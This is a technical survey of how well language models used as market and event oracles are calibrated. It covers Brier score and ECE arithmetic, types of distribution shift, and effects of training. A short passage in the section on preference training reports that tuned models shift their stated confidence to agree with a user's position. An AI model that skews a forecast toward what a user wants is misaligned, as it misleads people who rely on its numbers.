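# Calibration of language models used as price and event oracles when conditions change

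## What a language-model oracle is and how its calibration is measured

An oracle is a source of outside information that a market, a contract or a trading system acts on. The term comes from blockchain engineering. A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out by fixed rules. It cannot access information outside the blockchain on its own, so an oracle has to supply facts such as the price of a token or the winner of an election. Data feeds and panels of people have usually served as oracles. Large language models can read news and answer questions in ordinary language, and developers have begun to try them as oracles too.

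A language model used as an oracle usually gives a judgement with some degree of confidence rather than certainty. Anyone who acts on that judgement needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often the events it predicts occur. For example, about 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 80% should occur.

### Three tasks

Language models do three different jobs as oracles, and a wrong number costs money differently in each.

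An event forecaster states the probability of an event before anyone knows its outcome. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and prices for events on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on real-world outcomes. They turned each forecast into a one-dollar bet on whichever side was better value according to the model's probability. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5, the top-ranked model, got back about 94 cents per dollar. A single lost bet doesn't prove a probability wrong, but a long run of bets at wrong probabilities gradually loses money.

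A price forecaster predicts a future price, return or risk level, with a range or a distribution. Suppose a model gives a token now worth $100 a 5% chance of falling below $90 by tomorrow, and a lender relies on that forecast to lend $90 against the token. If the token actually falls that far on 15% of days, the loans will be short of collateral three times as often as the lender planned. The shortfalls also tend to happen at the same time, because falling prices affect many borrowers at once.

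The third job is done after the event, when a resolver decides whether the event occurred under a contract's rules and the contract pays accordingly. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, observes that this is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting. The best arrangement of models that Kota tested ruled correctly on 83.43% of 1,189 Kalshi questions, so roughly one contract in six would have paid the wrong side. A wrong ruling moves the whole stake at once from the people who were right to the people who were wrong. A resolver's confidence matters mainly for deciding which cases to escalate to a human.

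### A contract that pays a dollar

The event forecaster and the resolver usually both deal with binary contracts, which pay $1 if a named event occurs and nothing if it does not. In a prediction market the payout is fixed and the price varies, as Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain in *SoK*, whereas a bet with a bookmaker has a fixed cost and a payout that varies with the odds. All contracts on the same outcome are identical, so holders can sell them before the event. A "yes" and a "no" contract together pay $1, so a yes price of 60 cents goes with a no price of about 40 cents, ignoring fees.

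A buyer at 60 cents gains on average if the event has a probability above 60% and loses if it has a lower one. People who think it likelier buy, people who think it less likely sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that balance equals the average belief. In their basic model a trader with wealth y, who puts the probability at q when the price is π, buys

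x = y (q − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts, where a negative x means a sale. The formula follows from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Demand is proportional to q − π, so purchases and sales cancel when π equals the mean of q across traders, provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. If they are related, the price is a wealth-weighted mean.

The economist Charles Manski had objected that theory does not generally justify reading prices this way. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer gets three contracts per dollar, while a seller, who must put up 67 cents for each, can sell only one and a half. If traders care only about expected gain and stake everything they have, the market balances when there are twice as many sellers as buyers, so the price marks the 67th percentile of beliefs instead of their mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the arithmetic but show that this is the extreme case.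 With ordinary risk aversion and moderately spread beliefs, their calculated prices typically stayed within about a percentage point of the mean belief, with the widest gaps near zero and $1.

A price is a fair estimate of what traders believe on average, which is not the same as how often such events occur. Studies of oracles still use prices as a benchmark because no better one is available.

The demand formula also shows how much miscalibration changes the size of a bet. A trader with $1,000 who faces a price of 60 cents and a true probability of 65% should buy about 208 contracts, for $125. If the trader instead relies on an oracle that reports 75%, the formula gives 625 contracts, for $375, which triples the stake even though the true edge is still five points.

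### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. A forecaster can have discrimination without calibration, or calibration without discrimination. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that where 60% of answers are yes, a forecaster that says 60% every time looks perfectly calibrated. Such a forecaster doesn't help a trader choose between contracts. CAWCR, the Australian weather-research body, notes in its definitions for forecasters that a system can separate one kind of outcome from another even when its forecasts are wrong. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination, because a recalibration map (a function, fitted on resolved questions, that turns a stated probability into a corrected one) can change the numbers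 but cannot add information about individual events.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) records that Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2. Scores from different papers may therefore differ by a factor of two only because the papers use different versions.

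Ten invented forecasts illustrate how the measures work. The last three columns are needed only for the second version of ECE, described later.

| Forecasts | Stated probability of yes | Outcome | Squared error of each | Answer chosen | Confidence in that answer | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | yes | 0.8 | right |
| 4–5 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 | yes | 0.8 | wrong |
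| 6–10 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | no | 0.8 | right |

The squared errors sum to 1.6, so the Brier score is 0.16. To see where it comes from, group the forecasts by stated probability. Let group k hold nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, let fₖ be the share of them that came out yes, and let b be the base rate, the share of yes answers in the whole set. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

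The first term is calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is subtracted because better discrimination lowers the score. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is largest when half the answers are yes. In the table, events given 80% occurred 60% of the time and events given 20% never occurred, so calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. The base rate is 0.3, so discrimination is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score is therefore 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.16. A correction that changed every 0.8 to 0.6 and every 0.2 to 0 would lower the score on these ten questions only to 0.12.

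The Brier skill score sets the result against a forecaster that states the base rate every time, whose Brier score is b(1 − b):

Skill = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

The skill score here is 1 − 0.16/0.21, or about 0.24, so the forecaster's squared error is 24% lower than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. A score of zero means no improvement over the base rate, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

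The reference matters a good deal in practice. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six models, without news or prices. On the later questions four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That looks comfortable beside the 0.25 of a permanent 50%, but the base-rate forecast scored about 0.216, so the skill was only some 11% to 15%. (The comparison is a little hard on the models, since the base rate comes from the answers and nobody has it in advance.)

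### Two measures that share the name ECE

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the mean stated probability p̄ₘ and the frequency of yes fₘ, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |fₘ − p̄ₘ|

For the ten forecasts this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20, an average miss of 20 points.

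*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a bin can hide opposite errors. For example, if events given 62% occur 72% of the time, and as many events given 78% occur 68% of the time, a bin containing both has an average forecast of 70% and events that occur 70% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Small samples can show gaps where none exist. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer successes in five forecasts at 80% about a quarter of the time, so ten forecasts are too few to establish a forecaster's ECE, though they can illustrate the measure.

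A larger problem is that the name ECE covers two quantities. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recounts that ECE began as a measure for yes-or-no classification. Researchers later redefined it to work with many classes. The later version compares confidence, the probability the system gave its chosen answer, with accuracy, the share of chosen answers that were right. The two versions differ even when there are only two possible answers, because confidence in the chosen answer then never falls below 50%. A forecast of 20% for yes becomes 80% confidence in no and goes into the same bin as forecasts of 80% for yes.

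In the table, all ten forecasts have a confidence of 0.8 and eight of the ten answers are right, so the confidence version of ECE is exactly zero. The yes version is 0.20, because the forecaster overestimates the probability of yes by 20 points on every question. This makes it overconfident when it answers yes and underconfident when it answers no, and the two errors cancel when the confidence version pools them. The yes version is better suited to an oracle that prices yes contracts because it shows this error, which would lead a trader to pay up to 80 cents for contracts worth 60. Yang and colleagues use the yes version and report 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for the market prices.

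Mixing the versions gives a meaningless number. Comparing the stated probability of yes with accuracy gives forecasts 6 to 10, which were cautious and correct, a gap of 0.8 (0.2 against 1.0) and brings the total error to 0.50. Comparing confidence in the chosen answer with the frequency of yes also gives an error of 0.50 (0.8 against 0.3).

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which used 300 Kalshi questions, seems to have treated GPT-5.2's confidence in its chosen answer as the probability of yes. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was yes, while the formula for ECE refers to accuracy. The paper reports that 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were wrong, but also that accuracy in the top bin was 33.7%. Those figures cannot both describe the same answers. Averaged over all bins, the model's reported accuracy is 40%, which is the share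 of yes outcomes in the sample, but its actual accuracy was 65.3%. Only one of its 300 stated numbers fell below 50%, and a model that really leaned to yes on the other 299 questions would have been right only about 40% of the time. If the scores were mixed up in this way, much of GPT-5.2's reported ECE of 0.395, the worst in the study, is an artefact. The model was still overconfident, but by about 15 points rather than 40, since its mean confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy 65.3%.

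### Getting a probability out of a language model

A logistic regression outputs a probability by construction. A language model outputs text, and researchers get a probability from it in three main ways.

Researchers can get a probability from a language model in three ways. The first is to read its token probabilities. Before the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question, researchers take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and divide the first by their sum. The second way is to ask the model to write a number, such as "80%". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this needs only a single run and no access to the model's internals. It is therefore practical for models that a company offers only as a service.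 The third way is to ask the same question many times with some randomness switched on and use the share of yes answers as the probability, so fourteen yes answers out of twenty give 70%.

The probability a chat model writes in its answer can differ from the probability it assigns to the answer token. The model produces "80%" as a string of tokens like any other, and *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that language models get no explicit training to make such strings match how often they are right. If the token "yes" had a probability of 65%, nothing in the computation would force the model to write "65%" afterwards.

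Later training can widen the gap. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalised no more than one given with 55%, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human ratings compress stated confidence towards certainty. Its experiments also found one direction in the model's internal activations that tracks accuracy well and another, almost at right angles to it (a cosine similarity below 0.04), that tracks stated confidence. A model can therefore contain usable information about its likely errors that is not reflected in the confidence it states. Stated confidence also bunches on a few values. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence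 Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, training that penalises miscalibration does not easily correct this, because it hardly adjusts values that the model rarely produces. Bunching is a handicap when trading a contract priced at 97 cents, because an estimate of 95% favours selling and one of 99% favours buying.

Token probabilities are not a neutral standard either, because they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. They tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, for twenty combinations. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token scores' AUROC, the chance that a right answer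 has a higher score than a wrong one, rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In eight of the twenty combinations, the different text changed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE.

That result came from question answering with fairly small models, and calibration may depend less on the prompt and estimation method in forecasting. Yang and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, calibration changed little when they varied the prompt or the method of estimating the probability. It would still be unwise to assume, without checking, that a calibration result for one prompt or estimation method holds for another.

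### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model or a correction and the data to which it is later applied. Suppose an operator finds that events a model gave an 80% probability last year happened 60% of the time, and so corrects every later 80% forecast to 60%. The correction will be right next year only if events the model gives 80% still happen 60% of the time. For an oracle, at least six things can change that frequency: the date, the mix of topics, the base rate, the evidence supplied, the model version and the market regime.

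An event's date matters because a model cannot answer from memory about events after its training cutoff, the point where its training data end. The effect can be hard to see in an average. Li and colleagues found that the Claude models' Brier scores before and after the cutoff differed by only about 0.03, and the later scores were better. But heavily traded markets, which had been no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff, were harder after it. The time left before an event also matters. In Yang and colleagues' Kalshi data, several models beat the market price well before the outcome but did worse than the market as the outcome approached.

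Topic makes a larger difference. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on the same 34 geopolitical questions. With so few questions, the exact figures are not very reliable. But the six models differed in which topics they did best and worst on, and a correction that suits one model's mix of questions may not suit another's.

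When the mix of topics changes, the base rate usually changes too. In Nel's sample, 20.8% of election questions resolved yes, compared with 60% of questions about companies. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.165 for the election questions and 0.240 for the company questions. A forecaster with no skill who stated each group's base rate would therefore have a Brier score 0.075 worse on companies than on elections. That difference is more than twice the margin by which the best Claude model beat the base rate on Polymarket questions.

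The operator partly controls what evidence the model receives. On a subset of 100 events, Yang and colleagues gave models both news and market prices, only one of them, or neither. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. If a search tool fails, or a market is too thin to have a meaningful price, an oracle moves from one of these conditions to another, perhaps without notice to the person relying on it. Vendors also retire old model versions, and newer ones are not necessarily better. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, the Brier score on identical questions worsened by 0.009, a small change whose confidence interval excluded zero.

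A market regime is a period in which prices behave in a broadly similar way, such as a calm year or a crash. A change of regime affects price forecasters most directly, because a range that suited daily moves of 1% is far too narrow when they reach 5%. It also affects event forecasters, because base rates can change. For example, the base rate for a token falling by 10% within a month may be a few percent in quiet times and several times that in a panic. New kinds of question also appear during a panic, and the news the model relies on is least settled then.

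## Theory: why calibration fails when the questions change

An oracle can become miscalibrated without any change to the model, because calibration depends on the questions as well as on the model that answers them. To make this exact, let X stand for everything the oracle receives about a question (its wording, the date, news, prices). Let f(X) be the probability the oracle states, and let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The oracle is calibrated on a population P of questions if, for every probability p that it states,

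E_P[Y | f(X) = p] = p

The left side is a conditional expectation, the frequency of yes among the questions in P that receive the forecast p. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that such a definition depends on the population. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines the best recalibration map for a population as the function that turns each p into this frequency. A new population therefore generally needs a new map, even if the model stays the same.

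### The mix of topics

Suppose an oracle gives a probability of 80% to every question in a batch of sports and crypto questions. The sports events come true 90% of the time and the crypto events 60% of the time. If the batch has two sports questions for every crypto question, the overall frequency is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 80%, and the oracle is calibrated. If it has one sports question for every two crypto questions, the overall frequency is (0.9 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 70%, even though the oracle and the frequency within each category haven't changed. With a sports share of w, the overall frequency is 0.6 + 0.3w, which equals 80% only when w is two thirds, so the oracle was calibrated on the first batch only because that batch happened to have the right mix.

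A trader who buys every one of these contracts at 75 cents gains 5 cents per contract on average with the original mix and loses 5 cents with the new one.

Traders also change the mix by choosing what to trade. Suppose the market correctly prices the sports contracts at 90 cents and the crypto contracts at 60 cents. A trader who trusts the oracle's 80% will expect to make 10 cents by selling each sports contract and 20 cents by buying each crypto contract, but neither profit is real. If the trader acts only on expected profits above 15 cents, every trade will be in crypto, where the oracle is 20 points too high. So even an oracle that is calibrated on all the questions it answers may be badly calibrated on the ones that lead to trades.

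### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors as P(X) P(Y|X) or as P(Y) P(X|Y). Statisticians name the kinds of distribution shift according to which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | P(X), the mix of questions and evidence | P(Y\|X), the chance of yes given the evidence | Covariate shift |
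| Base-rate shift | P(Y), the share of yes answers | P(X\|Y), the evidence that goes with each outcome | Label shift |
| Relation shift | P(Y\|X) | Possibly P(X) | Concept shift |

A change in the mix of topics is an input shift, provided that the topic is part of the input X. An oracle that gave the true probability for every question would stay calibrated under any such shift, because each event it put at 80% would have an 80% chance of happening. Real oracles are calibrated only on average, so errors that cancel in one mix of topics may not cancel in another.

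The operator can correct for this by reweighting old results. In the example, the share of sports falls from two thirds to one third, so each old sports question gets a weight of one half and each old crypto question a weight of two. The weighted frequency is 70%, which is correct for the new mix, and the operator can calculate it before any new question has an outcome. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that never appeared in the old data, because there are no results of that kind to weight.

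In a **base-rate shift**, the share of yes answers changes, but each outcome still comes with the same kind of evidence. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a disease from symptoms. If the disease becomes rarer, sick people have the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is less likely to be sick. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the old population then needs a correction.

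The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the old base rate and p a forecast that was calibrated under it. In odds form,

p/(1 − p) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × π/(1 − π)

The ratio in square brackets is the strength of the evidence, and by assumption it doesn't change. The same equation therefore holds for the new forecast p′ and the new base rate π′ with the same bracket. Dividing one equation by the other removes the bracket, and taking logarithms gives

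log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) + log-odds(π′) − log-odds(π)

If the base rate falls from 50% to 30%, a forecast of 60% should be corrected to about 39%. The log-odds of the base rate fall from zero to −0.847, and adding that change to the forecast's log-odds of 0.405 gives −0.442. If the contract costs 50 cents, the correction turns a reason to buy into a reason to sell. The same correction lowers 80% to 63% and 95% to 89%, so the change in percentage points is largest near the middle of the scale.

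Because the correction adds the same constant to every forecast's log-odds, it never changes their order. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this to derive a test: a pure base-rate shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so if discrimination has changed, something other than the base rate must have changed too. (Platt scaling, which also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, contains the base-rate correction as the case where the slope is 1.)

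Correcting forecasts for a new base rate doesn't repair errors they already contained. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error keeps its size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose the oracle said 95% where 90% was right, an error of 5 points. After the base rate falls from 50% to 30%, the corrected forecast is 89% and the right answer is 79%, an error of about 10 points.

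An operator rarely knows the new base rate in advance. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) treats estimating it as the main problem, since individual probabilities can be updated directly once it is known. The operator can estimate the base rate without knowing any outcomes for the new questions. Suppose an oracle states only 80% or 20% and was calibrated on questions with a base rate of 50%, so that it gave 80% to four fifths of the events that occurred and to one fifth of those that did not. In a new batch it gives 80% to 38 questions out of 100. If the new base rate is π′, that share should be 0.8π′ + 0.2(1 − π′), and setting this equal to 0.38 gives a base rate of 30%. Maximum-likelihood methods extend this to forecasts of any value by choosing the base rate that makes the observed forecasts most probable. In the 2019 tests, maximum likelihood combined with a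 calibration step did better than two methods that require retraining the model.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption behind it. If the batch instead differs through an input shift, events forecast at 80% and 20% still happen at those rates. The base rate is then 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 ≈ 43%, and the forecasts need no correction. The same 100 forecasts are consistent with both assumptions, and a correction based on the wrong one would introduce miscalibration.

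The base-rate assumption probably suits resolvers better than event forecasters. An event that has happened produces reports, much as a disease produces symptoms, and those reports may look alike whether such events are common or rare. A forecaster's evidence comes before the outcome and may help to cause it, so there is less reason to expect P(X|Y) to stay fixed. The formula would turn an 80% forecast into 41% when moving from Nel's company questions (base rate 60%) to the election questions (base rate 20.8%). But evidence about an election is so different from evidence about a company's earnings that correcting for the base rate alone would be unreliable.

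In a **relation shift**, the same evidence leads to different outcomes than before. For example, a central bank might start cutting interest rates at inflation levels where it used to wait, or an exchange might adopt a stricter standard for listing tokens without announcing it. The questions and the news look the same as before, so the oracle gives the same answers, which are now wrong.

No check on the inputs alone can detect a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose the oracle receives the same distribution of questions, news and prices in two worlds, and only the outcomes differ. Events that it gives 80% happen 80% of the time in one world and 60% of the time in the other. Any alarm calculated from the inputs will go off equally often in both worlds, and so will any alarm calculated from the forecasts, because the forecasts are calculated from the inputs.

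Outcomes arrive slowly. An operator needs about 35 resolved questions, all forecast at 80%, to tell a frequency of 60% from one of 80% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change. If the questions take three months to resolve, the oracle will have been wrong for at least three months before the operator has that evidence. Watching the inputs is still worthwhile because a relation shift often comes with visible signs, such as news of a new rule, but inputs that look normal are not evidence that the relation has held.

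Whether a change counts as input shift or relation shift also depends on what the operator records. If the questions move from sports to crypto, an operator who logs each question's topic can see the change and correct for it. An operator who logs only the stated probabilities sees events at 80% begin to come true 70% of the time and can't tell why.

### Why next-token training can produce calibration

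A base language model, trained only to predict the next token, is often well calibrated on questions similar to its training text, even though nobody explicitly trained it to be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for how next-token training can remove miscalibration. This training minimises the average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next). Suppose a model puts 70% on its favoured answer to some questions and is right 60% of the time. Treating each question as a choice between right and wrong, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it should remove a miscalibration this easy to correct.

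They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no correction of this type would lower its loss. The remaining steps are conjectures with partial proofs. One is that training finds all the easy improvements. The other is that an improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before it begins to write, how likely it is to end up with its favoured answer, because it has to lower that answer's probability from the first word onwards. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not for models that reason at length first, because their eventual answer is hard to foresee, or for models trained further towards a different goal.

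Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. They asked each question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they gave short answers or single sentences, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles.

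This is discouraging for oracles in two ways. First, the models that companies sell for forecasting and resolution usually have instruction tuning and often reason at length, and the theory doesn't guarantee calibration under those conditions. Second, the argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Training can penalise a model for overconfidence about past elections, since the results are in the text, but not about an election held after the text was collected. Any calibration on such questions has to carry over from older ones.

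### What preference training changes

After next-token training, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's choices between answers (preference training). Many now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The best-known evidence that this further training harms calibration comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). It compared GPT-4 before and after the training, using the token probabilities the model gave to options A to D on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's confidence generally matched its accuracy before the training, but did so much less well afterwards. A few months later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in its written answers were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, so the training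 had not destroyed all the model's information about how likely its answers were to be correct.

OpenAI's comparison covers one long-superseded model and one set of exam questions. More recent studies mostly find an effect in the same direction, but they differ more on its size and cause. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. ECE rose in all five pairs, from a range of 0.017 to 0.097 in the base models to a range of 0.262 to 0.400 in the tuned versions.

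Those sizes deserve little trust because the paper's tables conflict. For the same base model (Llama 3.1 8B) on the same questions, three tables give 23, 38 and 63 as the number of wrong answers the model gave with at least 95% confidence. Tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. ECE, however, changes in the same direction throughout.

Chat formatting seems to contribute at least as much to the tuned models' confident errors as the changes to their weights, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights explain most of the problem. When they gave three of the tuned models a bare question without the usual chat formatting, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But by their own counts, removing the formatting eliminated 49% of the increase over the base models for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama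 3 8B. The effect of formatting fits with Kim and Kang's finding that token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer.

Their most informative experiment follows one open model, Tülu 3, through each stage of its training. The rates below come from a single table, so they should at least be comparable with one another. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
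|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

"Confident" means an average token probability of at least 95%, and the middle columns are shares of all questions. Confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, the figure emphasised in the paper, but confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled, so the last column is a better guide to calibration. A trader would have been about right to take the base model's confident answers at face value, but the final model's were wrong more than twice as often as 95% confidence allows. Calibration began to worsen with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

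Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not solve the problem. Disagreement among a model's sampled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but 0.51 in the tuned ones, little better than chance. The tuned models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Calibration could fail for several reasons. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes preference collapse, in which training towards the answer people like best lowers the probability of other answers that might also be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes the problem to scoring, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. It also reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their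 own than when a user supplies it, and that preference training can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user. A trader who mentions a large position in the prompt may therefore get a forecast skewed to favour that position. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than its base version to how a question was phrased, so a change in an exchange's question template could shift the model's forecasts.

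Preference training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after a standard form of preference training. When the model answered directly, ECE rose slightly on maths problems, from 0.861 to 0.884, but fell on science questions, from 0.093 to 0.068, and on common-sense questions, from 0.208 to 0.173. A variant that adjusted the reward for the model's stated confidence lowered the common-sense figure to 0.046. These tests started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the comparisons with base models. They do suggest that much of the harm comes from leaving stated confidence out of the reward.

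All of these experiments used questions with settled answers, and most used small models. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. GPT-5, which had extensive further training, was still well calibrated on Yang and colleagues' Kalshi events. Further training doesn't always make a model poorly calibrated, but it is a reason to test an oracle's confidence before relying on it.

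### What stale knowledge changes

A model can become overconfident after its training cutoff because the facts change. Suppose that at its cutoff a model names the holders of various public posts with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. If 3% of the posts change hands each month, only about 69% (0.97¹²) of the holders are still in place after a year, and the model's answers are right about 66% of the time. If the model treats its cutoff as the present, its confidence stays at 95% instead of falling to account for the elapsed time.

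Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly models become worse at predicting new text. They took three large collections of web text, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. They then tested every model on every year's text. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they reported excess loss, which is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, minus the loss on year t of a model trained on year t itself.

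In all three collections, excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and rose smoothly with the gap. It rose faster when models were tested on text from later years than on text from earlier years, and every oracle has to work on text later than its training data. Some of the drift came from the web crawl widening its scope in 2017, which caused a jump in the number of websites covered.

Excess loss isn't the same as miscalibration, because loss also rises when a model gets worse at discrimination. Thomas and colleagues went on to study how well old test results predict new ones, which is closer to an operator's problem. They tested 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks. Predicting next year's score from the average of all past years gave a mean error of 3.1 percentage points. Using only the latest year reduced this to 2.0 points, and a dedicated time-series model reduced it only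 slightly further, to 1.9. Scores on a set of coding problems changed much faster. Predictions for the coming month had an error of 8 points when based on last month's result and 19 points when based on a result from a year earlier. The study measured accuracy and similar scores, not calibration, but it would be surprising if an old calibration table stayed accurate for longer.

The two tested versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on recent scientific citations but better on questions about recent news articles. The training cutoff also doesn't explain every change in accuracy. Two Gemma 3 models had to classify Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019 as true or fake. Their accuracy changed substantially from year to year, even though their cutoff was in 2024 and exactly half of each year's posts were true, so the posts themselves, or the signs that distinguished true from fake, must have changed.

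If drift is smooth, it might be possible to predict its direction and adjust the model in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried this in *Temporal Generalization*. They updated models period by period on dated data, saved a copy at each step, and used the sequence of copies to build a model for future periods. Some methods averaged past copies, while others extended the latest parameter change further in the same direction. The tasks included predicting and summarising news text, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images, with models of up to 770 million parameters.

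No method consistently beat using the latest copy. Extrapolation did worse, and when the researchers used future data to choose the step size, the best step was often smaller than the trend implied, or even backwards. Shrinking all the parameters slightly towards zero helped on the two news tasks, apparently by reducing overconfidence, but not on the others. Madaan and colleagues conclude that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past. The models were small by current standards, and extrapolating calibration may be easier than extrapolating millions of parameters. Still, drift can make old results less useful without showing which way the next change will go.

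### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method. This seems to conflict with the discussion so far, in which calibration has looked hard to keep.

The forecaster has to use some randomness. If it followed a fixed rule, an opponent could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, which would leave the forecasts miscalibrated. The forecaster avoids this by drawing each forecast at random from a distribution. The opponent may know the distribution but must settle the outcome without seeing the draw.

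A simple method based on the same idea as the theorem shows how this works. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100% and keeps a running total for each. Whenever it forecasts p, it adds Y − p to the total for p. A positive total means that events forecast at p have happened more often than p, and a negative total means that they have happened less often. The total at 0% can never be negative, and the total at 100% can never be positive. Therefore, either some value has a total of exactly zero, in which case the forecaster uses that value, or there are two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive total and the higher has a negative one.

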